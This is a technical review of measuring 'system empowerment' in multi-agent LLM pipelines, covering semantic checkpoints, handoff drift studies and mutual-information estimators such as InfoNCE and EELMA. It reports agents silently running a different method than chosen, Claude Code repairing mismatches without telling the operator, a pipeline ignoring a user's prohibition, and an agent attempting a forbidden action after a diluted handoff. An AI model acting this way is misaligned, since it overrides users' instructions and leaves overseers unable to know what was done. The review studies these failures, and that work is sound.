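So high system empowerment does not require learning. A policy that ignored all rewards and chose its methods uniformly at random would get the highest possible score if the chain were faithful, because the measure requires variety from the policy. The paper's case is stronger as a claim about learning itself. According to its abstract, reliable autonomous learning requires both good actions and faithful propagation, which is plausible but does not depend on mutual information.

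The formula does not include the quality of the results. An even choice between a method that always converges and one that always crashes has 1 bit of system empowerment, while a choice between two excellent methods that give the same answer has 0. The paper's remark that a method which often fails is not empowering therefore does not follow from its definition. A method's contribution depends on how different its results are from the system's usual ones. For the faithful chain with the 95/5 policy, the rare method, which the policy has learned to avoid, counts as more empowering because each use contributes 4.32 bits, compared with 0.07 for the favourite.

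A similar conflict occurs when developers train language models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. *No Free Lunch* (2025) reports that performance rises as the entropy of the model's outputs falls. It cites an empirical formula from Cui and colleagues, $R = -a\exp(H) + b$, where $R$ is performance and $H$ is entropy. Under this formula, performance reaches a ceiling of $b-a$ when entropy falls to zero. But *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that performance can keep improving without a loss of entropy, and that the relation between the two depends heavily on the task. It also links severe loss of entropy to poor calibration, meaning that a model's confidence is a less reliable guide to whether it is right.

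These studies measure variety across the tokens a model generates, so a model could vary its wording a great deal and still pick the same statistical method every time. But the studies do suggest that the conflict is not inevitable. It is not inevitable in the bandit either, because if two methods are equally good, a policy can choose between them at random and keep 1 bit without any regret.

### Keeping the choice varied

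One way to preserve variety is to force some exploration. Lin, Ham and Bojinov (2026), in *Benefits and Costs of Adaptive Sampling*, study experiments in which someone wants accurate estimates for every option but also to avoid assigning people to the worse ones. Always using the best option would minimise regret but provide no observations of the others. They show that the best fixed compromise in an experiment with $N$ rounds gives each worse option a share of the rounds proportional to $N^{-1/3}$, so the number of trials it gets still grows in proportion to $N^{2/3}$.

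One of their rules explores in round $t$ with a probability proportional to $t^{-1/3}$, and otherwise follows a standard bandit algorithm. In the five-method example, assume that the proportionality constant is 1, that the rule explores evenly among all five methods, and that the standard algorithm has already settled on the best one. With a faithful chain, system empowerment would be 1.77 bits in round 8, 0.56 bits in round 1,000 and 0.08 bits in round 1,000,000. This kind of forced exploration therefore slows the decline but doesn't stop it. Exploring in a constant 10% of rounds would keep system empowerment at 0.56 bits, but the policy would lose 1.6 points a round forever and would no longer count as learning by the paper's definition.

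The way a rule forces exploration also affects system empowerment. Lin and colleagues' other two rules set a minimum number of trials for every option and try the least-used option whenever any option is below that minimum. Unless options are tied, the history completely determines this choice, as it does under a strict upper confidence bound, so the trial improves the estimates but adds nothing to system empowerment.

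Loachamin-Suntaxi and colleagues' own safeguard is the check that compares each new choice with the last. They write in one place that it rejects repeated methods, but their table of checks lists it as a warning that lets the pipeline continue, so it cannot guarantee variety. A strict ban on repeats could, at least with more than two methods, but the policy would have to leave the best method at least every other round and would lose 10 points each time it did so in the five-method example. In the 15-input test, the system chose Sobol twice in a row, with a larger sample the second time, and the repeat got the highest score of all three sessions.

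The remaining option is to return to capacity, which restores the maximum that Definition 1 leaves out. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* uses the maximising policy to score a state, not to predict what anyone will do. With two distinct methods, the capacity is 1 bit if the chain is faithful and 0.08 bits if the chain swaps the methods one time in three, whatever policy is followed.

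This removes the conflict with learning and seems the best of the three replies. However, capacity does not depend on the policy, so one would have to report the statistical component separately, for instance as regret. Capacity also shares two weaknesses with Definition 1, in that it ignores the quality of the results and gives the highest score to a chain that always runs the other method.

### Variability and controllability in children and adults

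The symmetry of mutual information provides another way to split the number:

$$I(A;O\mid s) = H(O\mid s) - H(O\mid A,s)$$

Here system empowerment is the variety of outcomes minus the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once one knows the choice. This is closer to the variability and controllability of Yiu and colleagues, who compare a dimmer dial with a light switch and with a dial that sets the brightness at random. A dimmer with eight equally used settings gives 3 bits and the switch gives 1. The random dial gives 0, even though its outcomes vary.

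For their experiments they designed "star machines" on a screen. Putting a star into a machine's small, medium or large slot produced another star. One machine always produced the same size, another matched the size to the slot, and a third produced sizes at random. If someone uses the three slots equally often, the split gives these values in bits:

| Star machine | Variety of outcomes | Uncertainty once the slot is known | Mutual information | Comparable chain of agents |
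|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same size | 0 | 0 | 0 | Always runs one fixed method |
| Size matches slot | 1.58 | 0 | 1.58 | Runs the chosen method |
| Random size | 1.58 | 1.58 | 0 | Runs a method at random |

Yiu and colleagues call the machine that always makes the same size "purely controllable" because its output is perfectly predictable. Loachamin-Suntaxi and colleagues define controllability more narrowly, as actions that reliably produce distinct outcomes, and by that definition the machine gives no control. The comparison also shows that this split does not match the statistical and communicative components. A chain that always runs Sobol has a severe communication failure, but the failure appears as a lack of variety in the outcomes, and the remaining uncertainty is zero.

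The first study involved 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults. They watched three machines each make nine stars, three from each slot. The stars stayed on the screen so that nobody had to remember them. Each machine then gained an extra-small slot, and participants had to make an extra-small star. The right choice was the new slot on the machine that matched size to slot. Among the adults, 81% chose it, as did 46% of the children. Guessing among the three machines would give 33%.

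Next, the participants made hats of different sizes. Adults chose a suitable slot 87% of the time, and children 56%. They also made light bulbs, which required them to apply what they had learned about size to brightness. For a dim bulb, 69% of adults and 48% of children chose correctly, compared with 17% expected by chance. Few relied on the random machine for any of these tasks, although it could produce all the sizes they had seen. Children used it more than adults did. The researchers suggest this may reflect noisier answers or a greater interest in gaining information.

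At the end, the researchers asked participants which machine they would keep. For work, meaning making new things, 75% of adults and 49% of children chose the machine that matched size to slot. The random machine was chosen by 20% of children and, according to the paper, 66.7% of adults, but the adult figure must be a misprint for 6.7%, which is what its test statistic implies. For play, 59% of adults still chose the matching machine, while children's choices split about evenly among the three. Both groups were more willing to keep the random machine for play than for work.

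In the second study, 66 children and 60 adults used two machines themselves. On one machine, the slot determined the star's size while its brightness varied at random, and on the other, the reverse was true, so the mutual information depended on which feature of the star was considered. When asked for an extra-large star, 63% of adults and 46% of children picked the correct new slot on the size machine, where chance was one in eight. When asked which machine they would keep to make things bigger, 80% of adults and 73% of children chose the size machine. The results were similar for brightness.

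These studies are good evidence that people recognise a machine that offers both variety and control, and that they use it when they need a particular result. They are weaker evidence that people seek empowerment for its own sake. Most of the tasks named a target, such as an extra-small star, and only the matching machine could reliably make several of these targets. When the children chose a toy with no target in mind, they showed no clear preference for the matching machine.

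Loachamin-Suntaxi and colleagues say that this work showed empirically that better causal models increase control and that greater control improves the models. Yiu and colleagues do argue for this, reasoning that causal relations are exactly those that allow effective interventions. But neither study tested it, since neither measured whether seeking more control improved anyone's understanding of the machines.

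## Experiments with semantic checkpoints

Loachamin-Suntaxi and colleagues try to keep the chosen method intact by having their agents exchange structured messages instead of free text, and by using semantic checkpoints to compare neighbouring outputs before the work continues.

### Structured messages

The system uses three kinds of structured message, which the paper calls schemes. The Coordinator writes a problem scheme once per session, describing the user's model and listing the feasible methods. Each choice of method comes with a method scheme. For Sobol indices on the beam model, this scheme specifies the software class the program must use, a minimum of 3,000 samples and the results the program must read out. Part of the Inspector's checklist comes from the method scheme. A diagnostic scheme returns the Advisor's findings to the Strategist. After one round on the beam model with 8,500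 samples, the scheme listed the cause of the problem as too few samples, a term from a fixed vocabulary, and specified the same method with 17,000 samples.

The Advisor still writes its diagnosis in prose, and ordinary code fills in the diagnostic scheme by searching that prose for known patterns, so a diagnosis in unexpected words could produce a wrong entry.

### Checking by similarity

A checkpoint uses a small language model to turn each of two texts into a vector of 384 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings tend to get similar vectors. It then calculates their cosine similarity:

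$$\cos\theta=\frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}}$$

Here $u_i$ and $v_i$ are the numbers in the two vectors, and $\theta$ is the angle between them. The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. If the result falls below a threshold, the checkpoint forces a retry or issues a warning.

| Group | Check | What it compares | If the check fails |
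|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | Archive | Current problem, past problems | Policy explores more |
| Selection | Request | User's message, context vector | Coordinator retries |
| Selection | Method | Proposed method, context vector | Strategist retries |
| Implementation | Template | Code template, strategy report | Warning to Study Agent |
| Implementation | Plan | Planned code changes, strategy report | Study Agent retries |
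| Implementation | Code | Finished program, strategy report | Retry or warning |
| Evaluation | Diagnosis | Advisor's diagnosis, results | Warning to Advisor |
| Evaluation | Novelty | New choice, previous choice | Warning to Strategist |

The transfer check is meant to stop the policy from applying old habits to a new kind of problem. The selection checks test for a misread request or an unsuitable method, and the implementation checks test for a program that departs from the chosen method. The evaluation checks test for a diagnosis with no basis in the results and for a policy that keeps repeating itself.

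The archive check uses a composite score instead of cosine similarity. The familiar beam problem scored 0.991 and a new heat-diffusion model with 20 inputs scored 0.243, so the system explored more on the second problem and started with Morris screening. The paper's text describes the code check as a warning, because code and prose differ so much in style that their similarity is a noisy signal, but its table of checkpoints lists the check as a block.

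The cosine thresholds start between 0.25 and 0.35 and then adjust to the scores seen during the session. The starting values are calibrated against the similarity of unrelated pairs of texts from the same field, so a pass means that two texts are more alike than such pairs usually are. A lower limit keeps the threshold from drifting below that level.

This standard is weak for this purpose because it only rules out unrelated texts. A report that specifies Sobol indices and a program that runs Morris screening could easily pass, since both are about the sensitivity of the same model to the same inputs. The adaptive threshold adds another risk, because the scores from an error that recurs every round help set the standard for later rounds.

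*Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) also measures drift by cosine similarity, but adds entailment tests, which check whether one text follows from another. Running these tests in both directions shows whether an agent preserved, expanded, reduced, contradicted or lost the original content. A contradiction can reuse nearly all the words of the original, so similarity alone may miss it.

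Similarity is also a poor substitute for mutual information. A similarity score compares one pair of texts, while mutual information depends on how outcomes change across different choices. A program whose comments repeat the strategy report could score well regardless of which method its code runs. The chain that always swaps two methods would fail every comparison of program and report, even though it has one full bit of system empowerment. Loachamin-Suntaxi and colleagues call cosine similarity a "practical proxy" for semantic consistency, and none of their experiments estimates mutual information.

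### Six sessions with and without checkpoints

Their main test used a model with four inputs and a budget of 15,000 runs. The user told the system not to use variance-based Sobol indices and asked for a moment-free method, which does not rely on quantities such as the variance, giving Chatterjee and Cramér–von Mises as examples. The researchers expected the implementing agents to revert to Sobol indices because most of the available code templates used them.

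In three sessions the checkpoints worked normally. In the other three, the authors set every threshold to −1 so that everything passed.

| Checkpoints | Chosen method | Executed method | Did the program follow the request? | Score | Checkpoint that reacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Sobol | Chatterjee | Yes | 82 | – |
| Off | Sobol | Sobol | No | 74 | – |
| Off | Sobol | Morris | No | 61 | – |
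| On | Sobol | Sobol | No | 80 | Method |
| On | Sobol | Sobol | No | 70 | Template |
| On | Sobol | Sobol | No | 53 | Method |

The chosen and executed methods differed in two of the three sessions without checkpoints and in none of the three with them. Such mismatches matter for learning because the policy can credit a score to the wrong method. In the first session, the Advisor correctly described the results as Chatterjee indices, but the policy still credited the 82 points to Sobol. Scores did not improve with checkpoints, averaging 72.3 without them and 67.7 with them.

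Six sessions are very few. If the checkpoints had no effect and two mismatches fell at random among the six sessions, both would land in the group without checkpoints one time in five.

It is also unclear whether the checkpoints prevented any mismatch. The plan and code checks, which compare the work with the chosen method, did not fail in any of the three sessions. The method check failed twice, but it compares the proposal with the problem and does not consider the program. The template warning is the most likely to have prevented a mismatch, because the authors trace the mismatches to templates for the wrong method, but it would explain one session at most.

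*Mutual Information Between Actions and Outcomes as a Measure of System Empowerment in Human-AI Communication* concludes that checkpoints preserve the mutual information between choice and outcome. These sessions cannot support that conclusion, because the policy chose Sobol every time. With no variation in the choice, the estimate of system empowerment from these records is 0 bits in both conditions.

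### The user's instruction

The user had ruled out Sobol indices, but the policy chose them in all six sessions. Only one session followed the request, and only by accident, because an implementing agent replaced Sobol with Chatterjee. That session got the highest score, yet the paper counts it as a failure and counts the three sessions that faithfully implemented Sobol as successes.

(Morris screening, in the third session, avoids Sobol indices but summarises effects by their means and standard deviations, so it isn't moment-free. The system's own rules also exclude it for a model with four inputs. Those rules restrict what the policy may choose, and evidently did not stop the program from running it.)

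The method check should have prevented this. According to the paper, it rejects Sobol indices when the user asks for a moment-free method, and it did so in the first session with checkpoints. The Strategist then proposed Sobol indices again, and the proposal passed. The paper doesn't explain why, but a similarity score depends on wording, so the same method can get a different result when it is described differently.

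The design makes such a lapse more likely. The printed example of a problem scheme has no field for a method the user forbids, and the three rules for filtering sensitivity methods use only the number of inputs, outputs and model runs. The Advisor's scoring also gives no points for following the user's instructions.

System empowerment can't detect the problem, because it measures only what happens after the choice. A chain that carries out every choice perfectly will also carry out one that the user prohibited.

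Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delegation*, observed the same kind of failure on a larger scale. They asked language models questions about several items at once, such as the release years of five books. In one arrangement, an orchestrator had to pass each item to a separate copy of the model with access to web search. GPT-5 often added details the user had not supplied. For older books, it specified the medium, such as "novel", in up to 98% of its requests, and 93% of these additions were correct, compared with 6% for books published after its training data ended.

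One question concerned *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel. GPT-5 asked its search agent about a song with the same title, and the agent correctly replied that the song came out in 2015. The handoff introduced no further errors, but the user still got the wrong answer. On the newer books, GPT-5's accuracy was 60% when it had to delegate the search and 91% when it searched directly. Changes to the request contributed to this gap, as did search agents' failure to report pages they could not open.

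### A planted swap

In a separate test, Loachamin-Suntaxi and colleagues deliberately corrupted a message. They used a standard benchmark with eight inputs and known Sobol indices. The policy chose the Sobol estimator, but the experimenters changed the method in the strategy report to Morris screening before the report reached the Refactor Agent.

With the code check switched off, the program ran Morris screening without an error. The Advisor detected the wrong method and gave the round 7 points. The policy attributed the failure to Sobol and tried other methods, reaching the target of 85 points in the third round. With the code check on, the similarity between the program and the original report fell below the threshold, and the Inspector rewrote the program. The first round then scored 95.17.

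This is the paper's clearest example of a checkpoint catching a wrong method, and it shows that a similarity score can distinguish Sobol from Morris in at least one case. But there was only one run per condition, and the test favoured the checkpoint because the code check used the intact report, while the Refactor Agent received only the corrupted copy. If the Strategist had put the wrong method in the report, the program would have matched the report and passed.

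The gap of 88 points is also hard to interpret. The higher score, 95.17, includes 43.67 points for accuracy, although the stated maximum is 35. Applying the maximum would reduce the total to 86.5, which still meets the target. The lower score, 7, was for running Morris instead of Sobol, which earned 61 in the earlier sessions. The problems were different, and the benchmark's known answers make errors easier to penalise, but part of the gap may come from inconsistent scoring by the Advisor.

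The repaired program also did not run the method the policy had chosen. The Inspector switched to polynomial chaos, which fits a polynomial to the model and calculates Sobol indices from its coefficients. The user still got the right kind of result, with an average error of about 0.003 in the first-order indices. But by the standard of the six sessions, this was another mismatch. If the policy credited the 95.17 points to the Sobol estimator, it made the same mistake as when it credited Sobol with the 82 points from Chatterjee's method.

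### Three sessions with 15 inputs

Another experiment consisted of three sessions of five rounds each on a function with 15 inputs, and the policy kept what it had learned from one session to the next. There was no comparison without checkpoints, so these sessions provide evidence about learning but not about fidelity.

The best score rose from 64.2 to 68.8 and then to 75.5. The average rose from 60.5 to 64.3, then fell to 62.7, and no round reached 85. Some of the variation is probably noise, since Sobol indices with 25,000 samples scored 64.2, 56.6 and 64.8 in the three sessions.

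The paper's explanation for the final improvement can't be right as it stands. It says the policy had learned from the first two sessions that Sobol indices did better with 50,000 samples than with 25,000. But the system first tried Sobol with 50,000 samples in the third session, in the round that scored 75.5. A likelier explanation is that the Advisor recommended a larger sample after noticing impossible negative indices at 25,000.

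### How often agents alter what they pass on

Several larger studies have measured what happens to information as language-model agents pass it on. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, simulated a sales team handling a customer's discount request. The agents turned a meeting transcript into a summary, a customer record, a forecast and then an email to the customer. The researchers checked the email for errors about whether anyone had approved the discount or submitted it for approval.

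*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied conditions that must hold before an agent may act. One agent correctly identified an unmet condition, another stage wrote a handoff, and a separate agent acted on that handoff. In one example, the handoff mentioned a missing security approval but called it a formality, and the last agent tried to send the document anyway. A similarity check might well pass such a handoff, because the topic stays the same and only what the next agent must do changes.

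In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) passed messages containing twelve facts through six handoffs. He told each agent to pass on everything and compared free prose with several structured formats.

| Study and condition | What went wrong | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Loachamin-Suntaxi and colleagues, checkpoints off | Program ran a different method | 2 of 3 sessions |
| Loachamin-Suntaxi and colleagues, checkpoints on | Program ran a different method | 0 of 3 sessions |
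| Ma and colleagues, ten models | Email misstated the discount's status | 38 of 150 runs |
| Sun and colleagues, condition copied directly | Condition lost its force | 0 of 336 runs |
| Sun and colleagues, approval left to the next agent | Condition lost its force | 92 of 120 runs |
| Sun and colleagues, repeated compression | Condition lost its force | 70 of 72 runs |
| Sun and colleagues, compression that keeps the fields | Condition lost its force | 20 of 72 runs |
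| Zeng, strong model | Fact missing or wrong after six handoffs | Up to 2.7% of facts |
| Zeng, small model | Fact missing or wrong after six handoffs | 18–39% of facts |

The rates depend so heavily on the experimental setup that there is no typical figure. Sun and colleagues designed most of their handoffs to put pressure on the condition, so their high rates show what can happen rather than what usually happens. Zeng's agents had the simplest job, which was only to repeat a message. The agents in the advertising pipeline of *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, where drift was pervasive, had to interpret and polish the text and had no explicit instruction to limit drift. Two mismatches in three sessions are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 9% to 99%.

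*Understanding and Bridging the Planner-Coder Gap* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence on the step from a plan to a program. The study reworded programming problems that three multi-agent systems had previously solved, and examined a sample of the resulting failures. In 113 of the sampled failures (75.3%), the plan was sound but the coding agent implemented it wrongly. The models tested, such as GPT-4o, are now old. One plan's instruction to remove all duplicates was correct, and in that problem it meant deleting every number that appeared more than once, but the coding agent kept one copy of each. Comparing the wording of the plan and the program would probably not have revealed the error.

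The same studies give mixed support to structured messages. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, keeping the fields during compression greatly reduced the damage. In Zeng's, the format hardly mattered for the strong model, but the small model lost only 4.7 percentage points of the facts between the first and sixth handoffs with a fixed set of fields, compared with 21.8 with free prose. Zeng still concludes that structure is "not an error-correcting code", because a wrong name planted in the structured message survived to the end in 97% of cases.

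Errors can also start in a structured field. In Ma and colleagues' simulation, errors in the discount's status most often started in a customer-record field that allowed only four values. Adding fields for the approver did not help. The final email was wrong in 12 of 30 runs with the extra fields and in 9 of 30 without them. Ma and colleagues suspect that agents take a completed field as evidence that someone has done the review.

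An agent can depart from its instructions without making an error. In *Agentic AI for Gravitational Wave Data Analysis* (2026), two coding agents followed a written procedure that did not fully match the software. In one run, Claude Code fixed three mismatches without telling the operator, while Codex reported each one before fixing it and restarting the affected stage. A checkpoint that required strict agreement with the procedure would have blocked necessary repairs, but when an agent doesn't report a repair, the operator no longer knows what the program did.

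Good outcomes can also hide damaged handoffs. Ma and colleagues found that later steps stopped 60 of 96 cases of incorrect information before they reached the customer, 35 of them at the step where an agent decided whether to send the email. Sun and colleagues replayed 64 handoffs, nearly all of them damaged, and the receiving agent attempted a forbidden action 85.2% of the time. Telling the agent to check for authorisation cut this rate to 1.6%, although the handoffs were just as damaged. Restoring the full condition cut the rate to zero and repaired the record for any agent that might use it later.

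## Estimating mutual information conditional on context

The worked examples so far used known probabilities. For a real chain of agents, we have to estimate $I(A;O\mid s)$ from a limited number of runs, and each estimation method has its own typical error.

### Counting

The simplest method is to run the system many times from the same state $s$ and count. If $n(a,o)$ of the $N$ runs had choice $a$ and outcome $o$, while $n(a)$ had the choice and $n(o)$ the outcome, the estimate is

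$$\hat I = \sum_{a,o}\frac{n(a,o)}{N}\,\log_2\frac{N\,n(a,o)}{n(a)\,n(o)}.$$

This works if there are only a few possible choices and outcomes and each combination has had several chances to occur. With fewer runs, the estimate is too high on average, because each choice produces only a few of the possible outcomes and so seems to determine the outcome more than it does.

Suppose a chain has 6 methods and 10 classes of outcome, and is so badly broken that the outcome has nothing to do with the choice. The true value is 0. The standard first-order formula for the bias is

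$$\frac{(6-1)(10-1)}{2N\ln 2}\ \text{bits},$$

which for 15 runs is about 2.2 bits, when the highest possible value is $\log_2 6$, or 2.58. The formula is itself unreliable with so few runs. If all methods and outcomes are equally common, one can calculate the average estimate exactly:

| Runs | Spurious bits, first-order formula | Spurious bits, exact average |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2.16 | 1.44 |
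| 60 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| 300 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Subtracting the first-order bias after 15 runs would therefore give a negative value on average. Leaving it in is no better, because the estimate would then average 1.44 bits for the broken chain and 2.31 bits for a perfect chain with a different outcome for each method, and individual estimates scatter around both averages.

Adding more contexts doesn't help if each has only 15 runs, because the bias is the same in every context and averaging doesn't remove it. With a single run per context, the estimate is too low instead of too high. It is always 0, however good the chain is, because one choice and one outcome show no variation.

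Text makes both problems worse. If every differently worded output counts as a separate outcome, each outcome follows only one choice, and the estimate equals the full entropy of the sampled choices. The estimate instead falls towards 0 if every differently worded description counts as a separate context, because hardly any context then occurs twice.

### The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

Counting estimates effective empowerment. Capacity also requires the best possible way of choosing actions, and the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm finds it when the probabilities $p(o\mid a)$ are known. As *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* describes it, the algorithm has five steps:

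1. Make all actions equally likely.
2. Average the actions' outcome probabilities, weighted by how likely each action is, to get the overall probability $p(o)$ of each outcome.
3. For each action, calculate $d(a)=\sum_o p(o\mid a)\log_2\frac{p(o\mid a)}{p(o)}$, which measures how far its outcomes differ from the average.
4. Multiply each action's probability by $2^{d(a)}$, then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
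5. Repeat from step 2 until $\sum_a p(a)\,d(a)$ stops changing. Its final value is the capacity.

The algorithm needs only one round for the robot with walls in front and on its right. Forward and right lead to the same outcome, which has probability ½, so the algorithm doubles the probabilities of those two actions. It multiplies the probabilities of back and left by four. After rescaling, forward and right each have probability 1/6, and back and left each have probability 1/3, which gives the capacity of 1.58 bits.

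Noise slows the algorithm down. For example, a chain might always run Sobol correctly but replace Morris with Sobol half the time. Choosing the two methods equally often then gives 0.311 bits. The first round moves the mix to 54% Sobol and 46% Morris, and later rounds move it towards 60% and 40%, where the mutual information reaches the capacity of 0.322 bits. The algorithm gives Sobol more weight because the chain runs it reliably.

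The number of comparisons per round grows with the square of the number of action sequences. A robot with four actions has 1,024 possible five-step sequences, so even with one sampled outcome per sequence, a round needs about a million comparisons.

The larger problem is that nobody knows $p(o\mid a)$ for a real chain, and running the algorithm to greater numerical precision doesn't correct errors in an estimated table. If the table is estimated from counted frequencies, the algorithm inherits the upward bias of counting and usually adds to it, because the table's capacity is at least as large as its mutual information under the observed choices.

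The alternative in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* is to learn a model of the transitions from examples. The model predicts several steps ahead by feeding each average prediction into the next step. This ignores the uncertainty in the earlier steps, so the predicted outcomes are too narrowly spread. As a result, actions tend to look easier to tell apart than they are. The paper also adds a little artificial noise to simulations that have none, because otherwise two actions that end in almost the same position would count as completely distinct. Recording the output of a statistical program raises the same problem of resolution, since two results may differ only in the last decimal.

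### A lower bound from a decoder

A decoder is anything that looks at the outcome and the context and assigns a probability to each action that might have produced them. It could be a small classifier or a language model with a suitable prompt. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, review a bound that Barber and Agakov published in 2003 and that works with any decoder $q$. With context included, it reads

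$$I(A;O\mid s)\;\ge\;H(A\mid s)+\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 q(a\mid o,s)\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over runs and $a$ is the action actually taken. The two sides are equal if the decoder's probabilities are exactly right. Otherwise the bound falls short by the average divergence between the right probabilities and the decoder's.

Suppose a system chooses among five methods with equal probability, so the entropy is 2.32 bits. If the decoder always gives the correct method a probability of 0.8, the bound is 2.00 bits. If it gives the correct method 0.8 in nine runs out of ten but only 0.001 in the tenth, the bound drops to 1.04 bits. A few confident mistakes can push the bound below zero, so it helps to stop the decoder from assigning extremely small probabilities.

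Estimating mutual information with a decoder takes far less data than counting, because the decoder can use the content of an outcome without seeing the same outcome twice. Its errors are usually underestimates, since a weak decoder misses information that is there. This holds only if the decoder is tested on runs it was not trained on, because a decoder that has memorised its training runs would seem to identify every action in them.

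Poole and colleagues point out that the entropy term is often unknown, which makes the bound hard to use. This is less of a problem for a chain of agents, where an experimenter can draw the methods at random and calculate the entropy from the design. The bound still requires the entropy given the context. Using the overall entropy $H(A)$ with a decoder that sees the context would wrongly attribute to the outcome any information that the context alone provides about the action.

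### Picking the true outcome from K candidates

InfoNCE, a method that van den Oord and colleagues introduced in 2018, needs no entropy term. It sets up a matching test. One of $K$ candidate outcomes really followed the action, while the others come from other runs, and a trained function $f$ scores how well each candidate fits. (From here on $K$ is this number of candidates.) Poole and colleagues proved that the result is a lower bound on the mutual information:

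$$I(A;O)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{e^{f(a_i,o_i)}}{\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{f(a_i,o_j)}}\right]$$

The fraction is the true outcome's score divided by the average score of all $K$ candidates. The true outcome is one of the candidates, so the fraction can't exceed $K$ and the estimate can't exceed $\log_2 K$. *When Does Text Inform?* (2026), a comparison of estimators for forecasting, lists a ceiling of 4.16 nats at 64 candidates, which is 6 bits (a nat, the unit for natural logarithms, is about 1.44 bits).

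The estimate can be below the true value well before it reaches the ceiling. If five methods are equally common and each result identifies the method that produced it, the true value is 2.32 bits. Even with a perfect scoring function, InfoNCE gives an average of 1.61 bits with 5 candidates and 2.28 with 64, because some of the other candidates come from the same method and fit the result equally well.

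Poole and colleagues found that bounds without this ceiling vary widely from one sample to the next when the mutual information is large. MINE, a popular neural estimator, produces values in practice that are neither upper nor lower bounds.

If the scoring function takes the context and the action as input, and the candidates come from many different contexts, it can do well by matching outcomes to contexts. For example, it can rule out a ranking of 15 inputs for a model that has only four, whatever method produced the ranking. Measuring the influence of the action alone requires drawing candidates from the same context or removing the context's contribution afterwards.

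### EELMA

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) takes the second approach. Its algorithm, EELMA, estimates effective empowerment from written records of what an agent observed and did. EELMA's design is based on *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), which argues that estimating effective empowerment is more practical than estimating capacity because it requires only samples of the agent's actual behaviour.

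Each training example has three parts: an observation $o$, the action $a$ that followed, and a later observation $o_*$. The algorithm picks the later observation at random, with near steps more likely than distant ones. A pretrained text encoder turns each part into a vector, which a trainable layer reduces to 32 numbers. One small network, $\phi$, takes either the vector for $o$ alone or the sum of the vectors for $o$ and $a$. A second, $\psi$, takes the vector for $o_*$. The score for a pair of inputs is the dot product of the two networks' outputs.

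EELMA trains both kinds of score at once with InfoNCE, in batches of 256. In one matching test the score has to pick the true later observation from the present observation alone, and in the other it also has the action. The estimate is the average difference:

$$\hat{\mathcal E}=\mathbb{E}\left[\phi(o,a)^{\top}\psi(o_*)-\phi(o)^{\top}\psi(o_*)\right]$$

If training succeeds, the two scores are approximately

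$$\log\frac{p(o_*\mid o,a)}{p(o_*)}+c_1(o,a)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \log\frac{p(o_*\mid o)}{p(o_*)}+c_2(o).$$

Subtracting them cancels $p(o_*)$ and leaves $\log\frac{p(o_*\mid o,a)}{p(o_*\mid o)}$, whose average is the conditional mutual information, plus the residual $c_1-c_2$.

The residuals arise because a matching test only compares candidates with one another. Adding the same number to the scores of all 256 candidates changes none of the comparisons, so training cannot determine that number, which may differ between observations or actions. If $c_1$ is on average 0.1 larger than $c_2$, the estimate is 0.1 too high. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a bias can remain, but write that both residuals vanish at the optimum as the number of candidates grows without limit. Their training objective, as printed, doesn't ensure this, because adding the same number to every score leaves it unchanged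 for any number of candidates.

One could remove the shifts by dividing each exponentiated score by its average over the candidates, as InfoNCE does. The estimate would then be a difference between two InfoNCE values, and the chain rule shows what it would be estimating:

$$I(A;O_*\mid O)=I(O,A;O_*)-I(O;O_*)$$

Each InfoNCE estimate is a lower bound on one term on the right-hand side, but the difference between the estimates is not a lower bound on the left-hand side. Suppose the true terms are 3.0 and 2.5 bits, so the action contributes 0.5 bits. If the first estimate is 2.0 and the second is 2.4, the difference is −0.4. If the first is exact and the second is 1.5, the difference is 1.5, three times the true value. With 256 candidates, neither estimate can exceed 8 bits. If the present observation alone nearly always identifies the later one, both estimates therefore approach 8 bits and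 the action seems to add almost nothing, even if its true contribution is larger.

Both problems explain why EELMA sometimes produces negative values, as it did for some actions in the web experiments, even though true mutual information is never negative. Song and colleagues attribute these values to sampling noise and approximation error and say that the lower bound "happens to lie below zero". They are right about the error, but calling the estimate a lower bound wrongly suggests that the true value can never be below it.

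### How accurate EELMA is

Song and colleagues tested EELMA on two games presented to language models as text. In Gridworld, an agent moves around a 5-by-5 grid with boxes in it. In Tower of Hanoi, it moves four disks between three rods, which allows 81 configurations. The games have a simple underlying state, so the researchers could compare EELMA's estimates with values they got by counting transitions between states. Across states, the two had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94.

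This is good evidence that EELMA ranks states in roughly the right order. It is weaker evidence about the size of the values, since the rank correlation would be the same if every estimate were doubled. The reference values also contain some of the counting bias, because they come from a finite number of recorded games.

For a harder test, a small language model rewrote the observations in varied wording. Counting now treated each new wording as a new state.

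| Game | Observations | Method | Error for a state (root mean square, bits) | Average estimate | Average reference value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | Fixed format | EELMA | 0.056 | 0.149 | 0.134 |
| Gridworld | Paraphrased | EELMA | 0.048 | 0.155 | 0.134 |
| Gridworld | Paraphrased | Counting | 0.302 | 0.011 | 0.134 |
| Tower of Hanoi | Fixed format | EELMA | 0.158 | 0.223 | 0.295 |
| Tower of Hanoi | Paraphrased | EELMA | 0.127 | 0.025 | 0.295 |
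| Tower of Hanoi | Paraphrased | Counting | 0.438 | 0.082 | 0.295 |

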